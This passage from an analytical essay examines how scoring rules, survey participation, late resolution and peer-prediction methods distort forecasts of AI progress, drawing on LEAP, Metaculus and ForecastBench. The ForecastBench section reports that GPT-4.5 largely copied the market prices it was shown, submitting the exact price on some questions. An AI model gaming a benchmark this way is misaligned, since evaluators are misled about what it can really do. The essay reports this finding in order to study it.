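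A second test supports this explanation. The researchers let people choose directly from the payments the rule offers, and most did not choose the one that should have been best for them. This task didn't ask them to state a belief, so their difficulty seems to lie in judging the payments. A later review by the same researchers, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers. Sun's *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (2022) found the same problem with a different payment method. Revealing the incentives increased false reports, and people spent no more time on the task.

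If AI experts behave like these subjects, someone who believes a breakthrough has a 5% chance might report 10% or 15%. Combining hundreds of answers wouldn't remove the error, because everyone's forecasts would shift in the same direction. Contests encourage the opposite error, exaggeration. A panel with prizes for top performers could produce both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

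The laboratory results may not carry over to LEAP, though. Superforecasters have had years of practice with Brier scores, and many of the panel's economists and computer scientists could prove that honesty is optimal. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people like these. In the meantime, an organiser can tell panellists that honest answers earn the most on average and put the arithmetic on a separate page for anyone who wants to check it. The institute is running experiments to find rewards for questions without a measurable outcome, and wants the rewards to be "transparent to forecasters". Going by the laboratory results, showing everyone the full formula could make the answers worse.

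### What a small bonus can buy

Even a forecaster who understands the formula may find the prize too small to justify an extra hour's work. Suppose a bonus pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) on one question, and an hour of reading would bring her forecast from 20 percentage points away from the best available estimate to 10. That would improve her expected Brier score by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 and raise her expected bonus by $3. To match the $100 an hour that the institute paid economists in its other survey, the formula would need to use about $3,300 instead of $100 for that one question.

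The choice of scoring rule has some effect on how much effort forecasters make. Noarov (2025), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, models an expert who can work to make her estimate more precise, and finds that some proper rules reward this effort more than others and that one is the best by his measure. An organiser could therefore get more work for the same money, but a better rule is unlikely to make a $3 reward draw as much work as a $100 one.

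Encouraging honesty takes less money because being honest takes no extra time. With the $100 bonus, an expert who shifts her answer ten percentage points from what she believes loses $1 on average. That may be enough to keep her honest if she has no strong feelings about the question, but she might happily give up a dollar if she wants policymakers to take AI more seriously, or less. She has little to gain by trying to manipulate the result, since one answer among 339 barely moves the median, but she may not care about that if she is using the survey to express her views.

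Murphy and colleagues don't discuss how the accuracy prizes compare with what their experts normally earn, and they haven't reported an experiment that varies the prizes within the panel. The Social Science Prediction Platform is more open about the amounts. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, members who complete 12 months and finish in the top half for accuracy receive an extra $300. Because the bonus depends on rank, members near the cutoff have a reason to distort their forecasts.

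Reputation may matter more to prominent experts than any of these sums. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it looks forward to identifying its most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics. An expert who hopes to be among the most accurate has a good reason to do the extra hour of reading, but also the same reason to exaggerate as anyone else competing for rank.

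## Who takes part, and which questions they answer

The organisers of a panel choose whom to invite, but the people they invite may decline. Open platforms have even less control, because their users also decide which questions to answer. Either choice can make a crowd forecast misleading, even if every forecaster reports exactly what she believes. People who expect fast AI progress may be more eager to join than people who don't, and good forecasters may avoid the questions where they could help most.

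### Why good forecasters skip uncertain questions

Suppose a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, where lower is better, and a forecaster's average is 0.16. A new question opens, and she knows its true probability, q. If she reports it honestly, her expected score is q(1 − q). This equals 0.16 when q is 20% or 80% and is higher everywhere in between, reaching 0.25 at 50%. Any question in that range worsens her average in expectation, although nobody could forecast it better. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, in general, someone with an average of p(1 − p), where p is below 50%, should answer only questions with a probability below p or above 1 − p.

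Any forecast between 40% and 60% scores worse than 0.16 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores 0.20 if the event doesn't happen and 0.30 if it does.

If she has answered 50 questions, adding one such question at 50% moves her average only from 0.16 to 0.162. But adding 50 of them raises it to 0.205, and she falls behind an equally skilled rival who skipped them all.

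A ranking of this kind would draw people to AI questions with obvious answers. Our forecaster would do better to skip the Manifold question on FrontierMath that stood at 45% and look for one about whether a model will score above 5%. The uncertain questions, where readers most need help, would lose their best forecasters.

Comparing people with the crowd reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a forecaster beats the crowd's Brier score by 0.05 on average, and the crowd gives a 5% chance to something she knows won't happen. Reporting 0% would beat the crowd by only 0.0025 and lower her average lead, so she skips the question and the crowd's forecast stays slightly wrong. Metaculus acknowledges that its average peer score can discourage strategic users from forecasting in such cases. The incentive has some merit, since it directs people's effort to questions on which the crowd is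 badly wrong. Tetlock advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help. Sempere and Lawsen reply that choosing easy questions is not a skill worth rewarding when somebody needs answers to the hard ones.

### Points for copying the crowd

If a platform adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, even a small lead increases the total, so forecasters have no reason to skip a question. However, they can then also gain by answering questions they know nothing about. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, and a fourth, who hasn't read the question, copies their average of 50%. Whatever happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.25, which is 0.06 better than the other three's average of 0.31.

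This works for any set of forecasts. If m is the average of the others' forecasts f, and o is the outcome, then

average of (f − o)² = (m − o)² + variance of the forecasts

The left side is the others' average Brier score, and (m − o)² is the copier's score. She therefore beats their average by exactly the variance of the forecasts, whatever the outcome. Her lead is largest on questions where people disagree most, as they often do about AI.

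The log score also rewards copying. In the same example, the copier's peer score is +14.9 whether the question resolves Yes or No. Metaculus' tournaments add up peer scores, so they give people a reason to copy. Copying the displayed crowd forecast will usually earn a positive peer score there, but this isn't guaranteed because that forecast is a median, not an average.

How many people do this is unknown. One of the two authors, who was in Metaculus' top 50 at the time, thought that under the old points system a newcomer who copied the median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Sempere and Lawsen also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the crowd. They are not very concerned about new users who start from the median and adjust it a little, because these users get practice and their adjustments may improve the crowd forecast.

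Copied forecasts do more harm when people don't update them. Suppose 30 of a question's 40 forecasters copied a median of 20% and never came back. A lab then publishes a strong result, and the other ten move to 60%. A plain median would stay at 20%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which should reduce the delay in responding to news but may not eliminate it.

### Ways to stop skipping and copying

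The simplest way to discourage skipping is to score an unanswered question as zero, as Metaculus' tournaments do. The minimum coverage in its yearly peer ranking has a similar effect, but only until a forecaster reaches it. After that, a forecaster who averages +20 has a reason to skip a question on which she expects +10, because answering it would probably lower her average and therefore her rank.

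To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the crowd forecast when a question opens, by default for two or three days and in some tournaments for weeks. This makes the first forecasts more independent, but a copier can wait until the crowd forecast appears. On a question open for six months, three days are less than 2% of the period over which Metaculus averages a forecaster's score. Metaculus has considered a separate ranking based only on each person's last forecast before the crowd's appears. Copiers would then have to find a number elsewhere, for example on Kalshi, and busy people could compete without having to keep updating for months. But this ranking would not reward updates, which Metaculus needs to keep its forecasts current.

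An organiser can also require everyone to answer every question, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest. LEAP, for example, requires its panellists to answer all or almost all of the questions in a survey. This is easier to require when people are paid. Volunteers who have to answer 40 questions to compete may leave instead, so a rule meant to stop people from choosing their questions can skew who takes part.

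The pair instead propose filling each blank with the crowd's median and scoring everyone on the full set. Suppose the crowd says 30% and a forecaster believes the chance is 60%. If she leaves the question blank, she expects a Brier score 0.09 worse than if she answers 60%. The question's uncertainty no longer affects her decision, because she gets a score on it either way, and nobody needs to copy the crowd by hand. However, she gets no extra credit for forecasting early, before a good median is available.

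Metaculus has also suggested letting each user decide irrevocably, before her first forecast on a question, whether that question counts towards her peer ranking. It doesn't seem to have adopted the idea. The user could then forecast on a 50% question without risking her rank. Metaculus admits that she would still choose strategically which questions count. She would also have little reason to work hard on the others.

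Finally, an organiser can let people choose their questions and adjust the scores for difficulty afterwards. *An IRT forecasting model* does this with item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the questions together. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a simpler method for questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the median forecast of a group of 39 superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 resolved questions, while the market scored 0.100. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.017, and a negative score means they did better than the market.

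In the institute's simulations, rankings based on the adjustment had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But Dominus finds that when the market's Brier score is 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 worse. The adjustment therefore makes forecasters look best on the questions where the market is least certain, and anyone who could choose their questions would have a reason to pick those. ForecastBench's contestants can't choose their questions, and correcting for the mix of questions barely changes the superforecasters' result.

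### Who accepts an invitation

LEAP's organisers know whom they invited, so they can compare respondents with invitees. Murphy and colleagues report two large differences. People working at top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and takes a strong interest in risks from AI, were twice as common among respondents (28%) as among invitees (14%).

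If all the respondents had come from the original invitation list, these figures would mean that lab staff were about 40% as likely to answer as everyone else, and people with ties to effective altruism about 2.4 times as likely. Some respondents came from later rounds of invitations and from referrals, so these ratios are rough. The definitions are also loose. The paper counts anyone who works on AI safety or catastrophic risks as having ties to effective altruism, and describes the "top labs" as ten labs in one passage and twenty in another.

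People from industry in general were hard to recruit. Of the 1,640 on the institute's full list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 of the 881 policy researchers (10.9%). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, also included few lab staff. Nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, or 4% of those who named a type of employer.

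### What reweighting can correct

Pollsters deal with uneven response by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented, and LEAP does the same. Suppose 100 experts respond. The 28 with ties to effective altruism give some AI milestone a 40% chance on average, and the other 72 give it 20%. The plain average is 25.6%. On the invitation list the two groups make up 14% and 86%, so the organiser multiplies each answer from the first group by 14/28, or 0.5, and each answer from the second by 86/72, or about 1.19. The average becomes

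0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% = 22.8%

LEAP adjusts for several characteristics, including age, gender, education, experience and continent. Correcting for one disturbs the others, so the organisers use raking, which adjusts for each in turn and repeats the cycle until all are close to their targets.

| | Invited | Responded | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
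| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting did not change the experts' median on a typical question, and that the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts. They also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The mix of these groups therefore doesn't seem to matter much on LEAP's questions.

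A survey's result may depend heavily on which members of a group answer, and reweighting can't fix that. Suppose everyone outside the labs gives the milestone a 20% chance. A third of lab staff answer the survey and give it 30%. The other two-thirds, who have seen stronger unreleased models, would give it 60% but decline to answer. The average belief of everyone invited is 25.4%. Lab staff make up 8% of respondents, so the survey average is 20.8%. Reweighting them to 18%, their share of those invited, raises it to only 21.8%, because this gives more weight to the lab staff who answered, and their answers don't reflect what the others believe.

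Nobody knows whether LEAP has this problem. The small effect of reweighting is not evidence against it, because reweighting uses only the answers of people who responded. The researchers acknowledge that their list of characteristics might not capture all the variation in opinion. They would learn more by taking a random sample of the people who declined and persuading them to answer one or two questions, perhaps for a much higher fee.

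Reweighting also depends on what the organiser wants the panel to resemble. LEAP gives each of its four fields a quarter of the total weight. Counting economists as much as computer scientists is reasonable, but facts about expertise don't require it.

### Who drops out

People who join a panel may drop out. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the probabilities of disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, and to try to persuade one another. Reportedly, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Consistent with this, 89 superforecasters and 14 biology experts completed a survey on pathogens before the tournament, and 73 and 7 completed another after it.

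Forecasting is a hobby or a second job for many superforecasters, while the experts had to fit months of unfamiliar work around their careers. Some participants later said the effort had reduced their motivation. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject or open to strange ideas, and either could affect how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The experts weren't typical to begin with, since about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

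Dropout can also look like a change of mind. If ten experts forecast 10% and ten forecast 2%, and half of the second group leave, the average rises from 6% to 7.3% even though nobody has changed their forecast. An organiser can avoid this mistake by comparing only the people who answered both times, but the result then applies only to people patient enough to answer twice.

### Who forecasts on open platforms

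Metaculus doesn't invite people to forecast, so researchers can't tell who declined. Platforms also seem to have published very little about the jobs, politics or beliefs of the people who forecast on AI, so researchers have little data for reweighting the forecasts to correct for who takes part.

Most people answer only a few questions. About 1,130 people entered the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, but only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The number of forecasters also varies a lot between similar questions. Metaculus' yes/no question about FrontierMath in 2025 drew about 13 times as many people as its question about the score, perhaps because a probability is quicker to enter. Metaculus' forecasts on AI therefore come from a different group of people each time, and a good record on one set of questions may be partly due to people who skipped the next set.

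Some forecasters may be fake accounts. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster can raise her relative score by creating accounts that forecast badly on the same questions. Suppose her log score is −0.4 and four rivals average −0.5, which gives her a peer score of +10. If she adds four fake accounts with log scores of −2, her peer score rises to +85. Her rivals' scores rise too, so the trick works best on questions that few other people answer.

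### AI systems as contestants

Computer programs also enter forecasting contests openly, and they can answer hard questions as easily as easy ones. The most successful bots in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question to run. The original rules of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) took advantage of this by requiring every AI system to answer 1,000 questions within 24 hours, too many for a team to do by hand. Human forecasters got a random 200 of them.

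If a system left a market question blank, the organisers filled in the crowd's forecast so that teams would gain nothing by copying it from the markets' websites. They accepted that some might find this too generous. According to Dominus, the benchmark now fills blanks with 50%, and a system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

Copying has remained a problem because many systems receive a recent market price along with the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the organisers' finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

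Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench reports results on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a contestant who submitted the supplied price unchanged would have scored about 71%. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, less than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

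The best AI systems do add something of their own. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger opened ForecastBench to outside entries in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Superforecasters still had a modest lead then. By July 2026, the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On market questions, the AI system Cassi scored 76.6% in August, compared with 75.6% for the superforecasters.

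Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human score came from a single exercise in 2024. The criticism is fair, because the superforecasters answered once, alone and under time pressure, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The superforecasters' published score on market questions also fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters, which will allow a more direct comparison.

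Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid these problems. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale where top professionals score 36, and that they would match the professionals in about six months. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup.

A bot's rank can depend heavily on how many questions the other entrants answer. In the earlier Cup, in spring 2026, one of Metaculus' own bots finished 33rd, in the top 3% of all entrants, but most of the people it beat had forecast on few of the questions. Among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of them, it also ranked 33rd, slightly below the middle.

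Strong bots can also make human scores harder to compare across questions. Suppose a forecaster's log score on a question is −0.40 and 20 other people average −0.50, so her peer score is +10. If 20 bots with log scores of −0.35 join and the platform counts them among the others, her peer score drops to +2.5. Everyone's score on that question falls, but the human forecasters stay in the same order. Over a year, however, people who answered the questions that bots entered would rank lower than equally good people who answered the rest. This would give human forecasters a new reason to choose their questions carefully.

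A platform can avoid this by scoring people only against other people, but it can't easily tell whether someone has copied a forecast from an AI system. Hiding the crowd's forecast doesn't prevent this copying, and a human leaderboard may increasingly reward people for choosing the right system to copy.

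## Scoring forecasts that resolve late or never

Milestone questions, such as whether a model will reach some score before a deadline, can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline. Scoring a platform's forecasts before then therefore gives a distorted picture of their calibration. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give a 50% chance to each of 100 milestones with a 2035 deadline. By 2028, perhaps 15 of the milestones have happened. All 15 resolved questions are Yes, so the forecasters' probabilities look far too low, because the 50 questions that will resolve No are still open.

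### How early resolution can reward exaggeration

Sempere and Lawsen found a flaw in Good Judgment Open's ranking score that comes from the same asymmetry. The platform averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days when she had an active forecast, then multiplied the average by the fraction of the question's open days that those days made up. When a question resolved early, the platform did not count the remaining scheduled days.

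Their example is a question scheduled to run for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens after two weeks and the question resolves Yes. Otherwise the event can no longer happen, and the question resolves No at the end of the year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, only the two weeks count, and her score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of the year, and the other 50 weeks have a perfect score of zero. Her expected score is

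0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and it is lowest when

p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

If she reports the 10% she believes, she expects a score of 0.081. If she reports 74%, she expects 0.026, and lower is better.

The result is easier to see in odds. Her first two weeks count 26 times as much after a Yes as after a No, so the rule multiplies her odds by 26. Her true odds are 1 to 9, and the rule turns them into 26 to 9, which is 74%. In general, if q is the chance of an early Yes and s is the share of the scheduled period that has passed by then, the best report is q / (q + (1 − q)s). For an event with a 1% chance that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, this gives 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this case, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

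Most questions distort forecasts less than this. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and none after that, a forecaster scores best by reporting 75%. The pair did notice that Good Judgment Open's early forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 were too high, as expected from the flaw. They don't think forecasters did this deliberately. People may pick up whatever habits have scored well.

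In 2021, Good Judgment Open and other sites built with the same software used the rule. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the IARPA tournament, but that other participants had voted to keep the rule. Its private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its rule since 2021.

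The flaw also casts some doubt on one result from that tournament. Good Judgment's winning method pushed combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In one of the pair's examples, this improves the score under the flawed rule (from 0.193 to 0.182) but worsens it under a corrected one (from 0.154 to 0.160). The pair guess the effect on the project's results was small. Good Judgment reported a lead of 35% to 72% over the other teams, so it would have won even if 10% or 20% of its accuracy had come from the flaw.

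### Metaculus' remedy and its cost

Metaculus avoids the problem by treating each moment of a question's scheduled life as a separate question whose weight is fixed in advance. In the example above, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whatever happens, and the expected Brier score for them is

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

which is lowest when p is 10%. Metaculus achieves this with the zeros it enters after an early resolution. It calls this "score truncation", a confusing name, because Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the practice that causes the flaw.

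A drawback of averaging scores over a question's full planned duration is that a correct forecast earns little if the question resolves early. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a benchmark within a year, and it passes after two weeks. Her forecast has a baseline score of +68, but it stood for only two weeks of 52, so she receives +2.6. If the question had instead run for the full year and resolved No, someone who gave No an 80% chance throughout would have received the whole +68. Forecasters who missed the breakthrough also lose little. A 5% forecast has a baseline score of −332, but after averaging it loses only 13 points.

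Honest forecasting is still the best strategy on average. But in a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress, many questions will resolve early, and the score gap between forecasters who expected the progress and those who didn't will be small compared with the gaps on questions that ran to the end. A ranking for that year would therefore give the least weight to the most important surprises.

### Why distant rewards lose their force

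Even a perfect scoring formula works only if the forecaster still cares about the score when it arrives. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a platform for questions about technology and security. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years to resolve, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

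His reasoning can be put into a formula. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an early Yes is q, and a score that arrives at the deadline is worth only a fraction d as much to her as a score that arrives soon. She then does best to report

q / (q + d(1 − q))

If she believes the probability is 30% and cares a third as much about the later score as about the earlier one, she should report 56%. If she doesn't care about the later score at all, she should report 100%. Metaculus' remedy can't prevent this, because the unequal weights now come from her own impatience.

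When a question can resolve only on one fixed date, impatience makes a forecaster's score matter less compared with everything else she cares about, without favouring either answer. The forecaster in the first section, who gained from publishing a higher number, overstated her belief by ten percentage points. If her score arrives in ten years and she discounts it by 5% a year, it is worth 61% as much to her now, and she overstates by 16 points. If it is worth a tenth as much, she has no reason to report less than 100%.

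Metaculus gives separate medals for longer periods, up to ten years, so long-term questions don't compete with short-term ones in a single year's ranking. This makes the comparison fairer, but a medal awarded in 2035 gives forecasters little incentive to do more research now.

### Money tied up for ten years

Delay costs more in markets, because traders pay at the start. Suppose a contract pays $1 if human-level AI exists in ten years, and a safe investment earns 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today. A trader who believes the chance is 80% values the contract at 0.8 × 68, or 54 cents, and the contract that pays $1 if human-level AI does not exist by then at 14 cents. If the first contract's price is 70 cents, she thinks it is ten cents too low, but she would still earn more from the safe investment. She has no reason to trade at any price between 54 and 86 cents. On a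 one-year contract, that range would be only 77 to 81 cents.

Late resolution distorts prices most for unlikely events. Suppose almost everyone believes the chance is 2%, but a few enthusiasts have pushed the price to 10 cents. Anyone who wants to correct it has to pay 90 cents for a contract against the event that will be worth 98 cents on average in ten years, a return of less than 1% a year. The price can therefore stay at 10 cents for a long time, and a reader who takes it as a probability will be wrong by a factor of five.

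Paying interest removes most of this gap. A Yes contract and a No contract together cost $1. If the platform invests that dollar at 4% and gives the winner the proceeds, the winner receives $1.48 after ten years. The trader's contract is then worth $1.18 in ten years (0.8 × $1.48), or 80 cents today, so she again has a reason to trade at any price that differs from her belief. But a professional who expects to earn 15% a year elsewhere would value it at only 29 cents, and interest doesn't protect anyone if the platform closes.

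A trader can also avoid the wait by selling early. But then her profit depends on what other people will pay when she sells, so she has to forecast their opinions as well as the milestone. Keynes described this problem in 1936 by imagining a beauty contest in which people win by guessing which faces the other players will choose.

### When the outcome makes the reward worthless

Some outcomes would destroy the reward itself. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays if humanity goes extinct, so it is worth nothing to a selfish trader even if she thinks extinction is likely. The same is true of points. If a reward is worth w times as much to a forecaster after a Yes as after a No, her best report is

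wq / (wq + 1 − q)

For extinction w is zero, so her best report is 0%, whatever she believes.

Human-level AI could have a weaker effect of the same kind. A trader who expects it to make everyone rich might value an extra dollar half as much in that world. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she will trade as if it were 33%. Another trader with the same forecast, who expects AI to take her job, might value a dollar twice as much and would trade as if the chance were 67%, because the contract insures her against that loss. The price therefore combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about what money will be worth, and nobody can separate the two from the price alone.

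### Predicting what other forecasters will say

When an outcome will come too late or never, an organiser can score forecasts against something available now. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes adding tests of how well people predict each other's judgments when feedback about accuracy is too slow. The main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues designed for questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organiser can pay her within weeks, even if the question is about 2100.

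Karger and colleagues use a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century to explain why this method might produce serious forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. If all three say 0, or all three say 100 million, none of them gains by changing their answer, so the method could reward them for being equally lazy.

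Suppose Anna always does the careful work, and the other two know that someone in the group does. If they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do the work themselves to match that number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* says more simply that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

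Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the argument can fail. For example, forecasters may be lazy, or two friends on opposite teams may agree on their answers in advance. The researchers' remedies include anonymous teams and prizes for good explanations.

A forecaster may also think the other team is biased. Suppose she expects human-level AI in 2035 but thinks the other team's median will be 2045. If the prize for matching that median matters nine times as much to her as being right, she will report 2044. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. This is less convincing for AI, where forecasters with strong records know they disagree.

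Finally, a forecaster may know something the other team doesn't. The researchers calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same document, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9^50). But to move the team's median, whoever finds it must also persuade the others. If the information is an unpublished result inside an AI lab, the other team may have no chance of finding it. In that case, a forecaster who knows the result earns more by ignoring it.

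The experiment described earlier, in which reciprocal scoring worked about as well as a proper scoring rule, is encouraging but doesn't test these difficulties. Its 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. When the researchers scored all the percentiles people gave, not just the medians, those rewarded for matching the outcome did slightly better. Participants under reciprocal scoring had to match a panel of superforecasters, who could themselves win prizes for accuracy and so had a reason to predict the actual outcome. On a question about 2100, nobody on either team would have that incentive.

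In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards forecasters for converging.

Other peer-prediction methods ask people for their own opinion and a prediction of everyone else's. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of a group expect human-level AI before 2040, but the group predicted on average that 25% would say so, each of the 40% scores ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. The others score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone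 who expects human-level AI before 2040 will therefore think the group underestimates how common her view is, and expect to score higher by stating it.

A related method scores each person partly by the predictions of those who chose the same answer, so people do best by choosing the answer that like-minded people choose. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that Prelec's method makes people more honest in online surveys. They also cite a proof by Waggoner and Chen (2014) that paying two people simply for agreeing draws out only what each knows and knows the other knows.

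These methods suit questions whose answers people may never agree on. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers might become capable of subjective experience. They also asked the experts to forecast their peers' answers, and those forecasts can be scored immediately.

### Letting a panel decide

A question about human-level AI may be impossible to resolve even after the event, because people will disagree about whether it has happened. With consensus resolution, the organiser can avoid this by saying in advance whose opinion will settle the question. In LEAP's eighth survey, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals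 on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert answered 80%.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used an even simpler version, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. One person is easier to ask than a panel, but he may change his definition of AGI or decline to answer.

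Neither version shortens the wait. The LEAP question could stay open for over 70 years, but the institute has so far committed to running the panel for at least three years. The panel's members will also change, so a forecaster has to predict the opinions of people who may not have been born yet.

She also has to allow for the panel being wrong. titotal, a blogger, gives an example that uses a scenario of rapid AI progress. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will say it was. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

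0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

which is well above her own 23%.

### The dispute over a percentage

titotal's example was part of a criticism of a question in LEAP's first survey. The survey described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each as the best match in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the scenario, and a footnote described it as the probability that panellists would choose it.

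A predicted share of people is neither of those. If the figures above are treated as shares instead, 90% of the panel would say "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 20% would say so if it weren't. The expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Under squared error, which LEAP uses, her best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be the median, 20%.

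The calculation also works backwards, from an expert's answer to her probability of rapid progress. If an expert with the same view of the panel answers 23%, her probability of rapid progress is about 4%. If she trusts the panel more and expects shares of 95% and 5%, the same answer implies a probability of 20%.

Many respondents probably did none of this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. If most respondents gave their own probability, the institute's first description was close to the truth, but nobody can tell how many did. Sceptics also had no option below the slow scenario, and Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, objected that even this scenario assumed a lot, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

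The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that it can score a forecast about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that such questions separate a person's own views from those of the group. A panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say. Karger also said that the report's main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence.

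titotal accepted much of this, but pointed out that someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will answer at random. One number can't distinguish these views. titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability as well, even though it can't be scored, alongside questions about the panel that can. This seems right. It costs one more line in a survey, and the unscored answer is the one most readers want. The AGI question in the later survey is an improvement, since it at least asks for a probability, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

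### Errors that everyone shares

None of these methods can correct a mistake that everyone makes. Each person's estimate can be written as

the truth + an error everyone shares + an error of her own

Suppose forecasts of the date of some AI milestone contain an individual error and an error shared by all the forecasters, each typically ten years. Averaging 25 people's forecasts reduces the effect of their individual errors to two years, but the shared error stays at ten. Reciprocal scoring doesn't reduce the shared error, because it rewards a forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the others', and the shared error doesn't change that distance. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model doesn't cover this case, because they assume that each forecaster receives independent information that is correct on average.

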